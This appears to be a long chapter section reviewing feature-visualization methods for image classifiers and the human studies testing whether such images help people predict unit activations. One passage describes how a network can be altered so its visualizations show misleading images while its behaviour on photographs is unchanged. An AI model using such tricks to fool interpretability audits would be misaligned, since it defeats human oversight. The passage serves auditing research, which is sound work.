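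For class outputs, Wei and colleagues took the patches from photographs of the same class, so the prior already contained that class's typical colours and textures. The arrangement of the patches is better evidence about the network, because the penalty allows any patch at any position. They optimized for one part of the last pooling layer at a time and found domes at the top, windows in the middle and doors at the bottom for the "monastery" class, and dog heads everywhere for the "terrier" class.

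In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune agree that the patches greatly improved the colours of reconstructed photographs. They are less satisfied with the class images, which lack detail and still contain repeated fragments, such as several lighthouses for the class "beacon".

### Starting from averaged photographs

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used photographs more loosely, as starting points, to separate the different kinds of image that activate a unit. A "bell pepper" output, for instance, responds to red, green and yellow peppers, and a single run may mix fragments of all three.

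"Multifaceted Feature Visualization" (Nguyen et al., 2016) starts each optimization run from an average of training photographs. To select them, it passes the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class through the network, records the 4,096 activations of a late layer for each, and compresses these activations into a two-dimensional map. It then divides the map into ten clusters and averages the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster. The resulting images for "movie theater" include rows of seats inside and the façade outside, by day and by night.

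A starting image changes neither a(x) nor p(x), only which local peak the search climbs, so the gradient can still lead away from that image. For the "ostrich" output, some runs produced ostriches even when the starting image was an average of photographs of wild dogs, cows and giraffes. For "bell pepper", starting images of stuffed or sliced peppers turned into whole peppers. The network may never have linked the stuffing to the class, or whole peppers may be easier for the search to reach.

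The starting image still makes some results hard to interpret. One run for "milk can" began with a blurry brown surface and ended with a can on a table. The brown area came from the training photographs, so the table may be weak evidence of what raises the class output. A run for "fishing reel" is more informative. It began with a photograph of one fish, and the optimization added more fish instead of a reel, which suggests that fish raise the reel score, much as arms raise the dumbbell score.

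The reason averages work so well is uncertain. They may provide a plausible layout of colours, or they may contain faint copies of the 15 photographs, which the optimization can recover. The optimized images often did not follow the outlines in the average and showed the object at a different size, which favours the first explanation. Nguyen and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive.

### Sampling instead of maximizing

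Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a visualization should be a distribution of images instead of a single best one. They look for a distribution q whose average activation is at least m and which otherwise stays as close as possible to the distribution p of natural images. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

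KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))]

This is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

where s(x) is the activation, written a(x) above, and Z makes the total probability 1. Statisticians call this a tilted distribution. A higher target m requires a larger β. At β = 0.5, an image whose activation is 4 higher than another's gains a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 in relative probability.

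The logarithm of q(x) is the objective from the start of this section, βs(x) + log p(x), minus a constant. Activation maximization with a prior therefore finds the single most probable image under q.

The most probable image can be very unlike a typical sample. For 100 independent random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the most probable combination is all zeros, but the typical distance from zero is √100 = 10. Under a bound derived by Zhou and colleagues, the chance that a sample lies within a distance of 5 is less than one in a million. Likewise, the most probable image of random pixel noise is flat grey, but practically no sample is flat.

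For the three-feature unit, the tilted distribution is a Gaussian with mean βΣw and covariance Σ, so each sample is the optimized image plus a random image from the prior. In this simple case, the optimized image shows exactly what the tilting changed, but it looks unlike any sample because it lacks the random variation. If a unit responds to several kinds of image, as the pepper output does, a single optimum can show only one of them, and samples are more useful.

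Zhou and colleagues also object to hand-made penalties. A penalty λR(x) implies the prior exp(−λR(x)), which can differ greatly from the distribution of natural images. The optimized image then shows a mix of features that activate the unit and features that lower the penalty, such as smoothness when the penalty is total variation.

The numerical test of this objection is weak. It uses points in a plane instead of images, with four clusters as the natural distribution. The regularizer is minus the vertical coordinate, so it favors higher points regardless of where the clusters are. Optimized points therefore end up far from the natural distribution. The experiment provides little evidence about total variation or blurring, which researchers designed to match real properties of photographs.

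The criticism of dataset search has better support. Keeping only the images above a threshold discards those just below it, so a small change in the threshold can change the selection. In the same plane, Zhou and colleagues compared this cutoff with the tilted distribution at the same average activation. At the highest average activation tested, the distance from the natural distribution was 0.62 for the cutoff and 0.51 for the tilted distribution, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

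### What the diffusion prior assumes

For real images, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model trained on ImageNet as p(x). At every denoising step, their program estimates the finished image, computes the gradient of the unit's activation, and nudges the image in that direction. The units are features from a sparse autoencoder variant trained on a layer of Meta's vision network DINOv3.

The samples follow the tilted distribution only approximately. Zhou and colleagues prove that an ideal sampler would reproduce it exactly, but that sampler needs a correction that is generally intractable. Their program uses the gradient at the estimated image instead, and turns the guidance off whenever the activation exceeds a cap.

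One feature illustrates what a range of samples can add. At low activations, the images mostly showed green surfaces with line markings, often without a clear ball. At high activations, they consistently showed a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more. A single image at the maximum would have shown the ball but might have missed the court. The feature probably responds to the court itself, since images without a clear ball still activated it. This is only one example.

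Even a strong prior loses influence as the guidance increases. For another feature, Zhou and colleagues compared sets of guided and unguided images using the kernel inception distance, which is larger when two sets differ more. The distance was 0.32 between two unguided sets. Between guided and unguided sets, it was 29.7, 49.5 and 64.7 at average activations of 6.2, 10.3 and 16.2. A researcher using this method still has to choose how far to depart from natural images.

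Sampling does not solve the problem of feature B either. The mean of the tilted distribution is βΣw, so on average B is as strong in the samples as in the optimized image. Zhou and colleagues define faithfulness by the activation that the images reach. Images containing both A and B can meet that standard, but they are not faithful in the stricter sense of showing only what the unit responds to.

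The photographs used to train the prior also matter. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces. One automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, but another barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. A prior can therefore score well on image quality without suiting the unit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that even a broad prior can favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

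### Matching the prior to the question

The best strength depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the question is whether a dumbbell output responds to arms, the prior should contain no information about arms, so small random transformations and a light frequency penalty are a sensible choice. If the researcher wants to know which photographs activate the output in practice, dataset examples or samples from a generative model are better, because the objects that usually appear with a dumbbell are relevant to that question.

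Running both kinds of prior on the same unit helps identify what the stronger one added. If an object appears only under the strong prior, the researcher can remove it from the image and measure the activation again. In the three-feature example, removing B from the strong-prior image leaves the activation at 1.25, while removing A reduces it to 0.25. In a real image, the patch that fills the gap can also affect the activation, so it is worth trying several fills, such as a blur and a piece of the surrounding background.

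## Testing whether the finished image explains the unit

Two images of the same unit, made with different priors, can both look convincing. Choosing between them requires checking separately whether each image excites the unit, looks natural, and helps a person predict the unit's response to other images.

A high activation shows only that the image excites the unit. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, 2023) removed the random transformations from two methods for visualizing the classes of a vision transformer. They recorded the class score and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when a set of images resembles a set of photographs.

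| Recipe | Class score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Their own, with random crops and noise | 5.05 | 208 |
| The same, without crops | 8.18 | 299 |
| The same, without crops or noise | 11.7 | 325 |
| 2017 recipe from *Feature Visualization* | 3.22 | 259 |
| 2017 recipe, without transformations | 12.4 | 313 |

In both recipes, the highest-scoring images were the least like photographs. The face optimized for the brain model TRIBE v2 likewise activated its target far more than a photograph did.

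A natural-looking image does not guarantee good predictions either. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, give the example of a unit that responds to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a meadow would excite the unit, but most people would conclude that the unit detects cows. An image can be easy to understand, which is what Mahendran and Vedaldi's 13 voters judged, and still mislead people in this way.

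### Predicting which photograph excites the unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, directly measured how well people could predict a channel's response. Participants saw images that strongly excited one channel of GoogLeNet, usually alongside images that excited it very little, and then chose which of two new photographs excited the channel more. One photograph came from near the top of the channel's activations on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and the other from the bottom, which made the task as easy as possible.

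The example images were either synthetic, made with the 2017 recipe and its published settings, or photographs from the same two extremes.

| Participants and channels | Examples | Accuracy with synthetic images | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 experts, 45 channels | Nine high, nine low | 82% | 92% |
| 23 people, 80 channels | Nine high, nine low | 72% | 91% |
| The same 23 people | One high | 64% | 73% |

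Without examples, the experts performed close to the chance level of 50 percent, so the synthetic images did help. But someone who guesses when the examples don't help still gets half of those trials right. If the experts guessed this way, the synthetic images helped in 64 percent of the trials in the top row and 44 percent in the middle row, compared with 84 and 82 percent for photographs.

Participants were also more confident with photographs, and the experts answered about 3.7 seconds faster with them. Expertise made no significant difference in the 23-person experiment. Choosing channels whose visualizations looked especially clear made no significant difference either, so channels with unclear visualizations do not explain the result.

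One objection is that example photographs have an unfair advantage when the test also uses photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that these explanations are meant to show how networks respond to natural images. That is a reasonable defence of the task, but the task also rewards showing features that only correlate with what the unit responds to. In the Gaussian example with features A and B, seeing both would help someone choose the right photograph even though the unit ignores B. Optimization is supposed to remove features like B, which would lower its score on this test.

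### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used a task in which correlations help participants less. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a different square covered, and chose the copy that excited the unit more. In one copy the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced the activation least. If a unit responds to a dog's eyes, for example, covering the eyes should reduce its activation more than covering the lawn.

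Each square was 90 pixels wide, or 40 percent of the image's width. The experiment covered 18 GoogLeNet channels, with 50 crowdworkers for each kind of example image.

| Example images or rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 60% |
| Synthetic images, 2017 recipe | 67% |
| Photographs | 66–67% |
| Photographs and synthetic images together | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important region | 66–67% |
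| Rule: choose the copy that hides less of the main object | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose hidden region varies less in brightness and colour | 63% |

Accuracy was higher with synthetic images than with no examples, but no higher than with photographs. Two simple rules reached 63 percent without any information about the unit, so most of the accuracy could be achieved without it.

The task cannot detect small differences between good visualizations. The partly blurred photographs show almost exactly which region matters, yet they helped no more than the other visualizations. Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers. Each accuracy has a margin of error of 3 to 5 points, so the study could have missed a modest advantage for synthetic images, but it should have detected the large one that the argument for optimization might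 lead us to expect.

Accuracy varied much more between channels than between kinds of example. It also tended to be higher when the effects of the two squares differed more. A study with a few hand-picked units could therefore report almost any accuracy.

These experiments are five and six years old, and both tested the 2017 recipe on a single network. Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the earlier comparison online with 260 people, and photographs again helped more than generated images. Two later studies applied the covering task to newer networks and methods, and their results depended on how each method made its images.

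### Networks altered to mislead

A visualization can be completely wrong if someone has altered the network. Geirhos and colleagues built a unit, A, that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a doughnut when visualized. It combines a doughnut unit D, a feather unit F and a detector E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for images from the optimization:

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

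A = B + C

The constant k is larger than any activation of D or F. Suppose k = 100, D = 3 and F = 8. For a photograph, B = max(0, 3 − 100) = 0 and C = 8 + 100 − 100 = 8, so A matches the feather unit. During optimization, B = 3 and C = max(0, 8 − 100) = 0, so A matches the doughnut unit, and the gradient pushes the image towards doughnuts.

Applying this to the whole last layer of GoogLeNet swapped the visualizations of all its classes, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. The same method could also replace a visualization with an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa.

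The trick works because optimized images are easy to distinguish from photographs, even partway through a run. Turning off jitter, rotation and scaling changed the images substantially, but the detector still identified them. A prior that made the images indistinguishable from photographs would make the trick fail, but much of their content might then come from the prior.

In a different alteration, Geirhos and colleagues added filters to ResNet50 that respond only when activations exceed those produced by photographs. All 512 channels in one layer then gave nearly the same visualization, with no change in the network's accuracy. They acknowledge that stopping the optimization at a moderate activation might avoid this problem, although someone who knew about the defence could adapt the filters.

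Both alterations require access to the network's weights, and Geirhos and colleagues agree that such sabotage may rarely be plausible. The risk matters most to an auditor who receives a network from a company with something to hide. For an ordinary network, the more relevant question is whether a visualization and a photograph excite the unit in the same way.

### Comparing the path through the network

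A visualization of the cat output should excite that output through many of the same earlier units as a photograph of a cat. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues used the 2017 recipe to make ten visualizations for each of ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes. At every layer of an unaltered GoogLeNet, they measured how well the visualizations' activations correlated with those of photographs of the same class.

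Similarity was scaled so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualizations stayed near 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, where a visualization of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of an aeroplane would be. Their similarity rose only in the last third.

A reviewer suggested that any unusual image might fail this test. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recalculated the scale with two other sets of photographs, one containing only objects outside the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in those sets were still more similar to each other than the visualizations were to the ImageNet photographs, so an ordinary change of dataset does not account for the gap.

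Layout might account for part of the gap. The correlation is computed over every value in a layer, so it depends on where features appear in the image. Most photographs have one main object near the middle, whereas a visualization may repeat fragments across the frame. Comparing the average activation of each channel would remove the effect of position and show how much of the gap remains. The test also covered only class outputs, so it does not show whether hidden units have the same problem.

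### What a maximum cannot reveal

Even a perfect search for the maximum leaves most of a unit's behaviour unknown. Here are two units that respond to the brightness of a single pixel:

```
brightness    0     0.25   0.5   0.75   1
unit 1        0     0      0     0.5    1
unit 2        0     0.5    1     1      1
```

Suppose two units have activations between 0 and 1, and both have their lowest activation at brightness 0 and their highest at brightness 1. At brightness 0.5, one is at its minimum and the other at its maximum. A prediction based only on where the lowest and highest activations occur would be the same for both units, so it would be off by at least 0.5 for one of them. Always predicting an activation of 0.5, without that information, is never off by more than 0.5.

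Geirhos and colleagues prove that this happens for neural networks in general. If someone knows only the inputs with the highest and lowest activation, and those two activations, no method of predicting the activation for other inputs can guarantee a smaller error than always answering halfway between the two known activations. Knowing that the unit's activation only rises with brightness does not help, as the two units above show. Prediction is reliable for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single number, but no image classifier is that simple.

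The theorem shows that a unit's extremes don't guarantee how it behaves otherwise, because for almost any unit it is possible to construct another with the same extremes and different behaviour. It doesn't show how often trained networks contain such pairs, so it doesn't contradict the 82 percent accuracy in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues. The theorem also applies to the top five or ten photographs in a dataset, so replacing synthetic images with photographs does not avoid the problem.

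Regularization can weaken the result in one case. Geirhos and colleagues note that a regularizer might make linear units predictable. Take two units whose pixels must lie between 0 and 1:

a₁ = 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1

a₂ = 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9

Both units reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1). Their unregularized visualizations are identical, although at (1, 1) the first unit has an activation of 0.9 and the second 0.1. Subtracting the L2 penalty x₁² + x₂² from each activation moves the best images to (0.45, 0) and (0.05, 0). The first pixel is nine times as bright in the first image because it has nine times as much weight in the first unit as in the second. Without the penalty, that pixel reaches its upper limit in both images, so the difference in weight isn't visible.

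Deep units are not linear, but some may be closer to linear than others. For 84 GoogLeNet units, Geirhos and colleagues compared how well people did on a prediction task with how much the gradient changed direction during optimization. People did better on units whose gradient changed direction less in the first few steps, with a correlation of −0.36. The straightness of the whole optimization path showed no such relation, so this evidence is preliminary.

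### MACO: fixing the strength of every frequency

MACO, the method of Fel and colleagues, replaces penalties with a fixed constraint. The Fourier transform describes each wave in an image by its magnitude, or strength, and its phase, or the position of its peaks. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and lets gradient ascent change only the phases. The phases determine where the waves reinforce one another, and therefore where edges and shapes appear. These two rows of deviations from the average have exactly the same magnitudes:

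```
100     0     0     0
 50    50    50   -50
```

MACO fixes the image's Fourier magnitudes, so high frequencies cannot build up and no penalty weight needs tuning. By Parseval's theorem, this also fixes the image's norm, so MACO is a stricter version of the constraint that Erhan and colleagues used in 2009. It still needs two random transformations, cropping and adding noise.

The constraint can also hide what a unit detects. If a unit responds only to fine stripes, MACO still gives its image the usual amount of every other frequency. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images.

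On three networks, MACO's images had modestly lower FID scores (231, 242 and 313) than images made with the 2017 recipe (250, 258 and 318). They also transferred better to six other classifiers, which assigned the intended class to 48 to 97 percent of MACO's images, compared with 20 to 64 percent for the older recipe.

They then ran the covering task with 174 people, using class outputs from VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Participants who saw MACO's images were correct significantly more often than those who saw images from the 2017 recipe. Those who saw the older images did not do significantly better than those who saw none.

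This is the best evidence that a change of regularizer can improve people's predictions. However, no participants saw photographs as examples, so MACO images may or may not help more than photographs would. Also, because the units were class outputs, recognizing a shark in the image may be enough to guess that covering the shark affects the output. Giving another group only the word "shark" would show how much the image adds beyond the class name.

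### VITAL: matching the activations of photographs

*VITAL* (2025) optimizes the image to produce the same distribution of activations as a set of reference images, usually 50, instead of maximizing the activation. The reference images are photographs of the class being visualized or, for a hidden channel, the patches of photographs that activate it most.

At several layers, the method sorts each channel's activations for every reference image and averages the sorted lists. Suppose two references give (0, 0, 1, 9) and (0, 2, 3, 7), so the average is (0, 1, 2, 8). If the current image gives (4, 1, 6, 3), the loss pushes its largest value towards 8, the next largest towards 2, and so on. The target is (2, 0, 8, 1), and the loss is the mean squared difference, 3.25. Sorting discards where a feature appears but keeps how often it appears, so the loss discourages an image full of eyes. For hidden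 channels, the method also weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the channel, to remove features such as background grass.

VITAL's gains look large on ResNet50. CLIP assigned the right class to 67 percent of VITAL's images, 13 percent of MACO's and 7 percent of those from the 2017 method, compared with 69 percent of real photographs.

The results of such comparisons depend heavily on how researchers run the older methods. In this test, ResNet50 recognized only 29 percent of the MACO images made from it, and 2 percent of larger ones. But in tests by Fel and colleagues, other classifiers recognized 82 to 97 percent of the MACO images made from a related network.

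The study's 58 participants rated how well class images matched a word and how well images of hidden channels matched highly activating patches. They also described class images in their own words. VITAL's images received far more high ratings than those from competing methods. Descriptions of its images were also closer to the class name: their median similarity to it was more than 0.2 higher, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

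People did not have to predict an activation in any of these tasks. The comparison with patches also favours VITAL, because it builds its images from the same kind of patch.

A smaller study, with 42 people, followed the covering protocol:

| Method | Accuracy, 4 class outputs | Accuracy, 9 hidden channels |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 recipe | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |

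The order agrees with the other results, but even the 2017 recipe scored more than 20 points higher than it did in the 2021 experiment, so these trials were probably much easier. The class percentages match 38, 39 and 42 correct answers out of 42. The published results don't give the accuracy of people who saw photographs or of people who saw no examples, so the benefit of the images themselves is unknown.

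### The unit or the reference images?

VITAL's images depend on both the network and the photographs they imitate. One experiment in *VITAL* separates these two influences by adding photographs from other classes to the reference set while leaving ResNet50 unchanged.

| Photographs from other classes | Images that ResNet50 recognizes | Images that CLIP recognizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 66.6% |
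| 5 | 100% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47.3% |

The network and its class outputs are the same in every row, so the fall in CLIP's accuracy must come from the reference images. ResNet50's own accuracy doesn't reflect the change. A high score on either measure is therefore weak evidence that the image shows what the unit responds to.

*VITAL* acknowledges that FID has a similar weakness, since the VITAL method optimizes for similar statistics. The method would probably also do well on the path comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, because it matches activations layer by layer. A picture of a cow in a meadow would pass that comparison too, even for a unit that responds only to grass.

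The class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, shows how much the references can add to an image. The standard VITAL image shows a whole mushroom. When the method weights features by their estimated contribution to the class output, mainly the cap and the spore colour remain. *VITAL* leaves this weighting out for classes by default because people find whole objects easier to understand, and describes this as a trade-off with faithfulness. The stem in the standard image may therefore reflect how mushrooms look more than what the network uses to recognise them.

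Activation remains a useful check on such images. For 90 hidden neurons in ResNet50, *VITAL* compared synthetic images with the 50 photographs that excited each neuron most. On average, the synthetic image activated the neuron more strongly than the photograph in 31 percent of pairs for the 2017 recipe, 26 percent for MACO, and 56 percent for VITAL.

Surprisingly, two methods designed to maximize activation produced lower activations than photographs did. But Geirhos and colleagues found that optimized images produced much higher activations than photographs in the ResNet50 layer they altered. Different settings or layers may explain the disagreement.

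A further test would keep the reference images fixed and change the network. A researcher could train one classifier on cows in meadows and another on cows against varied backgrounds, then visualize "cow" in both. If the grass stays equally prominent, it comes from the references.

### Checks to run before trusting an image

The first step is to state what the image suggests as a claim specific enough to test, such as "This unit responds to fur, with or without a face." The next is to check that the finished image, without random transformations, still excites the unit more than the best photographs do. If it doesn't, the optimization has not found the unit's strongest stimulus.

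The next test varies the regularizer's weight and the random seed together. For example, five seeds at each of three weights (a tenth of the chosen weight, the chosen weight and ten times that weight) give 15 images. If a feature appears at only some weights, the unit's responses to photographs can help determine whether it detects that feature.

The photographs should cover the whole range of activations, because the top nine may leave out a second kind of image that excites the unit slightly less. Looking at nine from the top, nine from around the 90th percentile and nine from the middle takes only a few minutes. If the photographs share a feature that the synthetic images lack, that feature could merely occur alongside the real cause, or it could be something the regularizer suppressed.

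The strongest check is to predict the unit's activations for new photographs. The experimenter sets some photographs aside before making any images, pairs them at random, and asks someone who has not seen their activations to choose the one in each pair that activates the unit more. Random pairs are harder to judge than pairs of photographs with very high and very low activations, but they are closer to how the network behaves in use. Someone guessing has a 2 percent chance of getting 15 or more of 20 pairs right.

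Comparing two visualization methods takes many more trials. The difference between accuracies of 82 and 92 percent equals two standard errors at about 90 trials per method, while the difference between 60 and 67 percent requires about 380. Answers from the same person or about the same unit tend to be similar, so more trials are needed in practice.

One comparison group should see no examples, another should see the unit's top photographs, and a third should see synthetic images of a different unit from the same layer. If people do as well with the wrong unit's images as with the right unit's, they are relying on general knowledge about photographs.

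Finally, researchers can test the suspected cause by editing photographs. For the fur unit, they can cover the fur in some copies and the face in others, using patches of equal size, and predict which change will lower the activation more. They can repeat this with several fill colours. Close-ups of fur without a face, and photographs of short-haired dogs with their faces visible, test the same claim without patches.
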